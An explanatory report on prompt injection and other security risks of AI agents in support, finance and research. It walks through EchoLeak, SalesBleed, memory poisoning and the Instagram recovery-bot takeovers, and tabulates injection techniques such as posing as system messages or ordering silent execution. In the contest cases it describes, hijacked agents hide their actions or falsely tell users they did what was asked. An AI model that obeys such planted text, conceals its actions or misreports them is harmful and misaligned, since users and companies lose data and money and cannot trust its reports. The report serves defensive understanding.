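# Security risks of AI agents in customer support, financial analysis and automated research

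## How a business agent works and where outside text enters it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, chooses a next step, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until the task is complete. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as querying a database, searching the web, sending an email or issuing a refund. Companies now use agents to answer customers, analyse filings and transactions, and gather and write up research.

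In all of these jobs, the agent reads text from people outside the company and has access to some of the company's systems and data. Most security problems with agents come from that combination, because an outsider can plant text that the model follows as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. For example, a support agent may invent a returns policy, or an early error in a financial analysis may carry through to the conclusion.

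### The loop

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Software around the model first assembles a context, which is all the text the model will receive at this step: the shop's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the customer's message, and a description of each available tool. The model then outputs a request, in a set format, to look up the order. The model cannot query the database itself, so ordinary code parses the request, runs the query and adds the result to the context.

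The model then receives the whole context again, with the order record added, and outputs a call to the refund tool. The code issues the refund, adds the confirmation to the context and calls the model once more. The third output is a reply to the customer with no tool call, so the code stops the loop and sends the reply.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, wrote this down formally as groundwork for a benchmark of how well different models resist attack. The language model at the centre, which they call the backbone, is a function $m$ that maps a context to an output. An output can be a message, a tool call or both. Four pieces of ordinary code surround it:

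- $f_{\text{in}}$ turns the request $I$ into the first context.
- $f_{\text{proc}}$ takes the latest output, carries out any tool calls and builds the next context.
- $f_{\text{stop}}$ decides whether to end the loop, either because the output signals completion or because the agent has used up its allowed number of steps.
- $f_{\text{out}}$ turns the last output into the response $R$.

So the agent starts from $C_1 = f_{\text{in}}(I)$ and repeats

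$$O_t = m(C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = f_{\text{proc}}(O_t, C_t, t)$$

until $f_{\text{stop}}(O_t, t) = 1$, when it returns $R = f_{\text{out}}(O_t)$.

In this description the model keeps no memory between calls. An agent can use what a customer told it last week only if code has put the old text back into the context. Everything that can influence the model at step $t$ is therefore in $C_t$, and a sentence from a web page read at step 2 can still be there at step 9 unless the code has removed it.

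The code in $f_{\text{proc}}$, not the model itself, moves money and sends email. So the harm a hijacked model can do depends on which tools the code offers it and what the code checks before running them.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary between orders and data

An attacker who controls part of $C_t$ can insert text $a$ to produce a poisoned context $C_t^p(a)$. Bazinska and colleagues count the model as exploited when $m(C_t^p(a))$ differs from the output it would otherwise have given. Taken literally, this definition would count too many attacks as successful, because language models vary their answers from run to run and even a harmless extra sentence can change the wording. For measurement, they use a stricter test, which scores how close the output comes to what the attacker wanted.

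Placing commands for an agent in a document is usually compared with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a form and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the input separate so that the database can never interpret the input as a command.

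David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. The developer's instructions and the outsider's document reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. The recruiter would treat that line as data about the candidate, but the model processes it as more text, which happens to be phrased like an instruction.

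Developers try to supply the missing boundary by labelling each stretch of the context with a role (system, user, tool result), and model makers train their models to give some roles priority over others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal representations and found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds and only weakly by its label. The labels make injection less likely to succeed, but they don't prevent it the way a parameterised query prevents SQL injection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its guide for security officers, *Zero risk isn't the job*, that models are getting better at resisting injection but some attacks still succeed.

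David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever close the gap completely. That judgement is based on how current models work, and a different architecture might overturn it. But part of the difficulty would remain, because people often want an agent to take instructions from a document. An employee who tells an agent to "deal with the requests in this email" is asking it to follow the email's instructions, but only within limits the employee hasn't stated. Bazinska and colleagues describe such weaknesses as insecure features more than bugs, since the ability to follow plain-language instructions is also what makes the model useful.

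### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent, and the model treats the attacker as its user. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) gave an early account of this attack, about two months after the term "prompt injection" appeared. It showed that simple handmade inputs could make GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, abandon its assigned task for another ("goal hijacking") or reveal the developer's instructions ("prompt leaking").

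In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions sit in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and likened processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to the conversation, and only has to leave the text where the agent will read it.

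Outside text can enter an agent in many places. An attacker can publish a web page and use ordinary search-ranking tricks to move it up the results, email an address whose inbox an assistant processes automatically, or trick a user into pasting the text in. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a human reader of a page affected the model, and they built an example with the instructions inside an image. An attacker can also use a short injection to direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

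According to Bazinska and colleagues, outside text can also enter through uploaded documents, files that a company has indexed for its agent to search, entries in the agent's long-term memory, and tool descriptions. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. A third-party plug-in comes with a description written by its developer, and the model reads that description as part of its context.

For a company, who could have written a passage in the context matters much more than where the passage is stored. Even in the company's own customer database, the "company name" and "comments" fields may hold whatever a stranger typed into a web form.

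The same support agent can be attacked by direct injection in its chat window and by indirect injection in a forwarded email or attachment. In a direct injection, the attacker sees the agent's reply, and the company may know which account the attacker used. In an indirect injection, the user is usually an innocent person who has made a reasonable request and may have no reason to suspect the answer.

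### Jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, used the term to mean mixing trusted and untrusted text in one context. Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safety training, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. People often use the two terms as synonyms, but Willison distinguishes them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He worries that developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a model into saying something embarrassing will conclude that it is the model vendor's problem.

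*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, from injections, which disguise a user's input as an instruction from the system.

This usage is far from universal. Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, notes that two standard references, OWASP's list of the top risks for language model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison's narrower sense is more helpful for business agents. Refunding an order and emailing a report are tasks the company built the agent to do, so training a model to refuse dangerous content doesn't teach it to refuse them when the instruction comes from the wrong person. A product that advertises "prompt injection protection" may address jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect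 injection or some mixture, so a buyer has to ask which.

Ordinary software flaws, by contrast, sit in the code around the model. If the shop's refund function never checks that the order belongs to the customer in the chat, a programmer can find the mistake and correct it. But there may be no faulty line to correct when a customer's wording leads the model to call a sound refund function in a case that the shop's policy excludes. The two problems can easily combine in a real incident. The missing ownership check might do no damage for years, until an injection leads the model to call the function with somebody else's order number.

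### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the underlying pattern, the confused deputy, long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person making a request, and that person gets the program to use those rights on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

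Tymshare's compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

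Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting with authority from two sources and having no way to keep them apart. The compiler was allowed to access the billing file, even though the user was not. Hardy proposed tying each permission to its purpose. The compiler would write statistics with a permission it held only for the statistics file, and would write debugging output only with a permission the user had given it.

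A support agent is in a similar position. It may be able to read every customer's record, even though the customer in the chat is entitled to read only one. The remedy is harder to apply to a model. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A model generates a tool call from its whole context at once, and the call doesn't reliably show whether the company's instructions, the customer or a paragraph in an attachment caused it. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and wants designers to limit what a confused one can do. The code around the model can still enforce such limits, and most serious defences are built into that code.

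### What data theft requires, and what other harm does not

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted text, have access to private data, and be able to send information to where the attacker can collect it. The attacker's instructions enter through the untrusted text. Willison named this combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks the theft, even if the model would still follow injected instructions.

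The outward channel can be hard to spot. Besides email tools, any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even one that only loads an image, because the image's address can contain the stolen data and the attacker's server logs every address it receives. A link that the user clicks works the same way. With direct injection, the attacker may not need any of these, since the agent's ordinary reply already goes to them. A support agent that reads customers' messages, can open other customers' records and answers in the chat therefore meets all three conditions even without an email tool.

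Bazinska and colleagues list five aims an attacker might have besides stealing data: inserting content such as a phishing link, distorting a decision, disabling the agent, misusing its tools, and getting it to produce forbidden material. An attacker who gets the agent to refund the wrong person or pay a changed account number does not need a way to send data out, because the damage is done when the tool runs.

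Meta allowed for this in its "Agents Rule of Two", a design rule that permits an agent at most two of three properties in one session. The first two are close to Willison's, but the third is wider and covers an agent that can "change state or communicate externally", so issuing a refund counts, as does sending an email. The rule still permits an agent that reads untrusted documents and can act but sees nothing private, because it has only two of the properties. Such an agent can still approve something it should have rejected.

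### Three kinds of agent

The three kinds of business agent differ in who can write to them and in what happens if someone abuses that access. Several test cases in Bazinska and colleagues closely resemble these agents. One is a shopping assistant with tools for orders, discounts and refunds. Another is an investment adviser that reads a company's due diligence PDF, which contains the attacker's text, and fills in a structured recommendation.

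They also sketch a pair of agents, one that researches companies on the open web and one that trades on its reports. Only the trading agent can place orders, but text from a web page can still reach it through the reports. When an agent's reports feed another system, the last column of the table should also list what that system can do.

| Agent | What it reads | Who outside the company can write to it | What it can do |
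|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Chat messages, emails, attachments, account and order records | Customers, people posing as customers, anyone who fills in a web form | Open accounts, change orders, issue refunds and discounts, send replies |
| Financial analysis | Filings, due diligence documents, invoices, transaction records, market news | The companies under analysis, suppliers, anyone who can send an invoice or write a payment reference | Score and recommend; in some set-ups, prepare payments or place trades |
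| Automated research | Search results, web pages, papers, and often internal files | Anyone who can publish a page or post a paper | Search, open links, combine outside and internal material, write reports that people or other agents act on |

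## How planted text takes over an agent and hides that it did

Planted text works only if an agent reads it, the model treats it as an instruction, and the agent has a tool that can carry it out. Often the attack also depends on the user not noticing, since a user who spots a wrong refund or a missing email may be able to fix it. A defender can stop the attack at any of these points.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that these attacks have come to resemble malware, and calls them promptware. It divides an attack into seven stages, modelled on the "kill chain" that security teams use to describe conventional break-ins.

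| Stage | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | The agent reads something the attacker can write to |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a refusal or a rule (jailbreaking) | Weak resistance in the model; unnecessary if the model would do the task anyway |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model looks for files and tools within reach | Several steps of work; unnecessary if the attacker already knows the system |
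| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | A memory or document store that the agent reads again |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | Persistence and access to the internet |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or applications | Shared data, a messaging channel or broad permissions |
| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, moves money or does other harm | Tools with the necessary rights |

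Few attacks go through every stage. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can skip or merge stages, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that the stages don't have to happen in order. The table has no row for concealment because Brodt and colleagues treat evasion as part of the other stages.

### An email that hides a deadline

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a critical contract deadline and a fake marketing email in which the attacker instructs the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the assistant does both and gives the user a normal-looking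 summary of the other messages.

An attacker can plant the text just by getting an email delivered. A spam filter might catch the email, but the email needs no malicious attachment for the filter to find. The assistant will almost always retrieve the email, because it can't check for urgent messages without reading the inbox. A company could restrict the assistant to known senders, but this wouldn't work for a support team that has to answer strangers.

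The contest made the attacker's job easier in other ways. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A real attacker would have to discover or guess details such as the name of the tool and the identifier of the deadline email.

The model then has to treat the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, and safety training gives little protection, because marking an email as read is a harmless request on its own.

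Finally, the assistant needs a tool that can change an email's status. Checking for urgent messages requires only permission to read them. If the surrounding code gave the assistant only read access for this request, the deadline email would stay unread and the user might still find it. But the assistant could leave it out of the summary, which requires no tool.

### Why the user does not notice

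The contest's designers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's task. A simple rule could flag an email assistant that opened the payroll system, but it would let the assistant mark a message as read, because that is part of its normal work. The user is also unlikely to notice, because they asked for a summary to avoid reading the inbox themselves, and the summary doesn't show what was left out.

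This explanation is plausible, but the contest didn't test it. Dziemian and colleagues left it to later work to study what happens when the harmful action is closer to the task or further from it.

An agent can also report something false. In another of the contest's scenarios, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker has disguised text as a change of platform policy and planted it in an existing review. The hijacked assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user it posted the five-star review.

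Most agent products let users inspect the tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think the logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed it. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply showed any sign of the attack. Some scenarios also required the reply to mislead the user about what the agent had done.

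Concealment often failed. About 16% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, produced the harmful action, and the reply met the judge's criteria for concealment in about 53% of those cases. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, the reply met those criteria in about 24% of the cases where the harmful action occurred. Many hijacked agents therefore left some sign in their replies, though a busy user might easily miss what the judge picked up.

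A company can rely less on the model's account of what it did if the code that runs the tools displays its own record beside the reply, such as "1 email marked as read: contract deadline". The model can't edit this record. The record would reveal the changed status in the email scenario and the one-star review in the shopping scenario, but it wouldn't show that a summary had left something out.

### What persuades the model

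Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the techniques in each attempt, then checked the labels and narrowed them to 27 families by hand. The table shows some of these families and how often attempts using each one succeeded.

| Family | What the attacker's text does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated reasoning | Poses as the model's own thoughts | 4.3% |
| Suppressed checking | Tells the model not to think critically | 4.1% |
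| Rewards and punishments | Promises points or threatens shutdown | 4.0% |
| Imitated boundaries | Uses formatting that appears to end the outside document | 4.0% |
| Pretended simulation | Presents the task as a game or test environment | 3.7% |
| Imitated conversation | Adds invented messages from the user and assistant | 3.7% |
| Imitated system message | Poses as the developer's instructions | 3.6% |
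| Claimed authority | Poses as an administrator, a developer or the user | 3.4% |
| Claimed urgency | Invents an emergency that leaves no time to check | 3.3% |
| Silent execution | Tells the agent to act without mentioning it | 3.0% |
| Emotional appeal | Relies on sympathy or friendliness | 1.6% |

Several of these families imitate a more trusted speaker, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label.

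The ranking is not very reliable. About 3.2% of attempts across the contest succeeded, and 24 of the 27 families fall between 3.0% and 4.3%. Attempts used four families at once on average, so the rates overlap and don't isolate the effect of any one technique. The contest also ran most models with their reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether imitated reasoning works as well on a model that is writing its own.

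A few prolific participants skew the data too. The 50 most active people, out of 464, accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person could submit the same technique many times. In the pretended-simulation group, for example, all 63 successful attacks came from one participant. A single template, which told the model it was inside a "holodeck" with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This shows that one piece of text can defeat many systems, but it is weak evidence of how well simulations work in general.

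The variety matters more to a defender than the order. A filter for known phrases can catch a copied template, but *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* points out that two attacks can have the same structure without sharing any wording.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the stages in a widely used commercial product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 11 June 2025 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

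The attack began with one email to an employee. Only employees could ask Copilot questions, but anyone could email them. Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, to keep them from reaching the model. The discoverers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot, according to their own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

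Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It searches for material relevant to each question and adds what it finds to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Many such systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and select the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on common workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

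Once the email was in the context, it instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there, which could include internal files and the earlier conversation. This made Copilot a confused deputy, using its own access on the sender's behalf. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside it.

The researchers still had to get the data out, and Copilot couldn't send email. They had it write a web address containing the data, and worked through three obstacles:

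1. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. Its filter missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting language that Copilot used.
2. A link needs a click, so the researchers used an image, which a browser loads automatically.
3. Microsoft allowed the page to load images only from approved sites. One approved site, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch another address on request, so it passed the data to the attacker's server.

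The email also gave a made-up compliance reason for never mentioning it, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, though the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

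Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents in the context, filtering more strictly, and tightening the limits on where the page can send requests. The measures that stop data from leaving look the most dependable, because the missed link format and the overly permissive Teams service were ordinary software flaws, whereas the classifier could only estimate a text's purpose, and the researchers defeated it by rewording an email.

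*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft reported no known exploitation of the flaw against customers. It also notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The basic method was not new either. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in the same product in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. A phishing email made Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click. EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click. On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

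### When the planted text stays

The EchoLeak email could affect more than one conversation because it stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could find it again. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, since the text returns only when a later question causes Copilot to retrieve it. An attacker influences the agent more reliably through memory poisoning, which means getting text into the agent's own long-term memory. Some products load that memory into every conversation.

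*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, sets out the mechanism. At the start of session $t$, the memory system takes the user's request $x_t$ and selects what to recall from the existing memory:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

When the session ends, it updates the memory using $\tau_t$, the record of everything that happened, including the results of tool calls:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

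If the agent reads a poisoned web page in session 3, the page's text becomes part of $\tau_3$, and the update may copy it into $M_3$. Once there, the text can reappear in any later session, even if the attacker has taken the page down.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways text can get into an agent's memory. The agent may obey a request to remember something, or follow a standing instruction from its developer to save useful information. It may also save text when it summarises a long conversation to free up space. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which can include a harmful step from the task.

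The tests covered two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model. After each attack, the researchers inspected the agent's memory. If it contained the attacker's content, they started a new session with a related question. On OpenClaw, 34% of attacks wrote the content to memory, and 17% of the stored entries affected the later session. On Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it remember useful things but also made it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a tool to do so.

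The hardest attacks to detect contain no instruction. In one example, a document about network administration states, as though it were company policy, that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain website. An agent may save this as a useful fact and later send an employee to that site. Multiplying the rate at which agents saved such false facts by the rate at which they later used them gives a success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

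Filters designed for prompt injection often miss this kind of text. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs but only 43% of those without. They recommend checking what the agent is about to save, strictly limiting what it may store, and recording where each entry came from. Their results come from a single model, and for email, Slack and web browsing they supplied the malicious text directly instead of having the agent fetch it.

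Models may differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to planted memories. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used one language model to refine a reusable attack on others, meant to plant a false memory about the user. The attack wrote its memory in up to 99.8% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it did so in only 15 of the 200 cases designed to influence an agent's later actions. For the attack to take effect, the system must then recall the memory and the model must act on it. When a separate program managed the memories, all three steps succeeded in 41% to 74% of the tests of conversational behaviour.

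Earlier figures for memory poisoning call for more caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known attack had a reported success rate above 95% at writing to memory, but largely under idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that deletes duplicates would stop that attack.

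### Remote control and spread

A poisoned memory can give an attacker continuing control. In October 2024, a researcher showed this by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for new instructions. The attacker could then change the agent's task by editing the page. The attack needs both the planted memory and access to the outside page, so a company can stop it by clearing the memory or blocking the page's address. Brodt and colleagues found only two attacks that worked this way among the 36 incidents and studies they examined from February 2023 to January 2026.

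Spread to other agents or applications was more common, appearing in 11 of the 36. In Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, an email made an AI assistant copy the attacker's instructions into the messages it sent. If a recipient used a similar assistant, it could pass them on again. The same thing can happen inside a company when one agent writes a report and another acts on it. The attack continues only if the second agent treats the first agent's output as an instruction and has a tool that is useful to the attacker. A company can interrupt the spread by also treating anything an agent writes after reading outside text as untrusted, even when it arrives from an internal system.

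Brodt and colleagues also report that attacks are going through more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case had more than five. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, so the trend shows what attackers can do but doesn't measure how often they do it.

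## Customer support agents: account access, customer records and invented policies

A support agent has to answer strangers because many of them are customers, whereas a company can restrict who writes to its finance team. Companies also connect the agent to accounts, order records and refunds, because an agent that can only quote the help pages will pass every difficult case to a person.

Account recovery combines these problems in their worst form. The person asking wants control of an account but can't prove their identity in the usual way, by logging in. In March 2026 Meta gave this job to an AI assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Its product page offered "solutions, not just suggestions", including password resets, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The Reuters report carried in Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights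 security risks of automation* (2026) explains that Meta introduced the assistant because users who lost their accounts had long complained that they couldn't reach a human.

### The Instagram takeovers

At the end of May 2026, attackers posted messages mocking President Trump from the Obama White House's Instagram account, which had been unused since 2017. They also took over the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, and seized short user names, which people resell for large sums.

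A video on the messaging service Telegram claimed to show the method, which Krebs on Security (2026) described:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home town.
2. The attacker started a password reset for the target's account and chose to chat with the AI assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which the attacker controlled.
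4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password.

The attackers never had to log in or break into a database, though Meta's system sometimes asked for a video selfie. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a claim, sourced to a single security blog, that attackers passed this check by generating a video from the victim's public photos.

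The request should have failed at step 3 or 4. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system was supposed to compare the email address the stranger gave with the one on file. It didn't because of a bug "in a separate code path", so the reset link went to the stranger's address.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, still protected the accounts that used it. The attackers said their method failed on those accounts, and Meta's letter also contradicts The Decoder's early claim that they had bypassed the protection.

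### How many accounts, and what Meta disputes

Meta first denied the breach, saying in a statement that "There was no breach of our systems and people's Instagram accounts remain secure" (quoted in TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password*). Within days it was filing breach notices with US states. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May.

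The figure of 20,225 covers people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta treats it as an upper bound because some of those resets may have come from the real owners, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Some reports wrongly gave it as "at least 20,225".

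A few days later, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported a larger figure. According to internal Meta documents, the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts, of which attackers breached about 20,000 and changed the user names of more than 3,500. This is compatible with the earlier count if someone triggered a reset for the other 14,000 or so accounts but couldn't get in, although Isaac and Tan don't say so.

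Accounts of the dates conflict. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, but The Decoder and TechRadar date an emergency fix to the evening of Friday 29 May. The Decoder also repeats a claim that Telegram channels mentioned the method as early as late March, before the period given in Meta's filing.

Meta says that on the day it identified the attacks, it switched off the tool and cancelled every unused reset link the faulty path had produced. It then made the affected users verify their identity again. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, Meta said it had fixed the bug and warned that attackers might also have reached linked Facebook and Threads accounts.

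According to the internal documents, Meta left all its products running and paused only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. That may be the same tool under another name. Meta told Isaac and Tan that, because of automated support, 30% more users in the US and Canada had recovered hacked accounts in the previous year. If that's right, switching the agents off would make it harder for victims of other attacks to recover their accounts.

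Meta mainly disputes the cause. It wrote in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and a spokesman blamed failed back-end checks.

### Prompt injection or a missing check

Security experts who spoke to Reuters described the attack as prompt injection. The Decoder agreed and also called the assistant a confused deputy. Others placed the fault elsewhere, including Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, who told Reuters that "the model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls".

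The two descriptions lead to different repairs. If the model was the problem, Meta should train it to resist manipulation and filter suspicious messages. If authorisation was the problem, Meta should write code that blocks reset links to unverified addresses, whatever the model outputs.

On Meta's account of the bug, the email check determined whether an attacker could get an account recovery link, regardless of how gullible the assistant was. If Meta had used an ordinary web form with the same faulty code, an attacker could still have typed in an email address and received the link. If the check had worked, an extremely gullible assistant might have promised to help, but the attacker would not have received the link.

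The attackers' request was also ordinary. People who have lost access to their old email address do ask companies to use a new one, and the published accounts don't show the attackers disguising the request or overriding an instruction. Whether it counts as injection depends partly on Meta's standing instructions to the model, which Meta hasn't published. If Meta instructed the model to refuse unverified addresses, the attackers did get it to violate that instruction. Missing authorisation is still the better diagnosis, because it explains the takeovers whether or not Meta gave that instruction.

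That diagnosis excuses Meta less than its letter implies. Meta chose to connect a publicly available assistant to a function that could give an account away, and it launched the connection without a working check. The explanation also comes only from Meta, and outsiders can't inspect the code.

A rule that sends links only to the address on file will also lock out honest customers who have lost access to that address. The Decoder suggests a push notification to a device that Meta has already verified, but a customer whose phone was stolen may have lost access to both. Somebody then has to judge other evidence, and if the selfie claim is accurate, some of the evidence Meta accepted was easy to fake.

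Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. But an employee who is tricked affects only their own cases, and a colleague may notice. Anyone who opened the chat could exploit the flaw in Meta's system. If the official count and dates are right, attackers took over up to about 450 accounts a day on average for more than six weeks.

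### SalesBleed

The Instagram attackers spoke to the assistant directly, but indirect injection can also reach customer data. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, showed this in Agentforce, the platform Salesforce customers use to build agents. It published the attack under the name SalesBleed on 24 September 2026.

Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a company's customers, contacts and deals. One of its standard features, Web-to-Lead, puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a possible customer. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, sets out the attack from Zenity's report:

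1. The attacker fills in the form and includes hidden instructions for an agent. This takes no password or account.
2. Salesforce saves the submission as a record in the company's CRM.
3. An agent processes the record in the normal course of business, for example because an employee has asked about new enquiries.
4. The model follows the planted instructions and uses its Query Records tool to collect company names and deal sizes.
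5. The agent puts the data into a web address, and a DNS lookup carries it to the attacker.

The last step relies on the Domain Name System (DNS). Before a browser can load anything from an address, it must look up the name in DNS to find which computer it belongs to. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for names within it. If the stolen data is part of the name, the lookup sends the data to that server, even if the browser never loads a page and the employee never clicks on anything.

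Zenity asked only for company names and deal sizes, but noted that it could have requested any data the query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

In *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese security news report, 三村 (2026) describes a variant in which the planted text made Agentforce post a phishing message in Slack, the workplace chat service. Employees would probably trust such a message more than an outside email because it comes from their own company's agent.

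Zenity reported the problem to Salesforce in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. The published accounts describe a demonstration by researchers and report no theft from a real customer.

### Why the earlier repair did not stop it

Salesforce had dealt with a very similar attack a year before, called ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. It also began in a Web-to-Lead form. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the attacker put instructions in the form's "Description" field, which normally holds a customer's comments. Noma rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

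ForcedLeak got the data out through an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list of approved websites. Anyone could have bought the domain and received whatever an agent sent there. Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing its "Trusted URLs" list on agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The software was then meant to remove links to any site not on the list.

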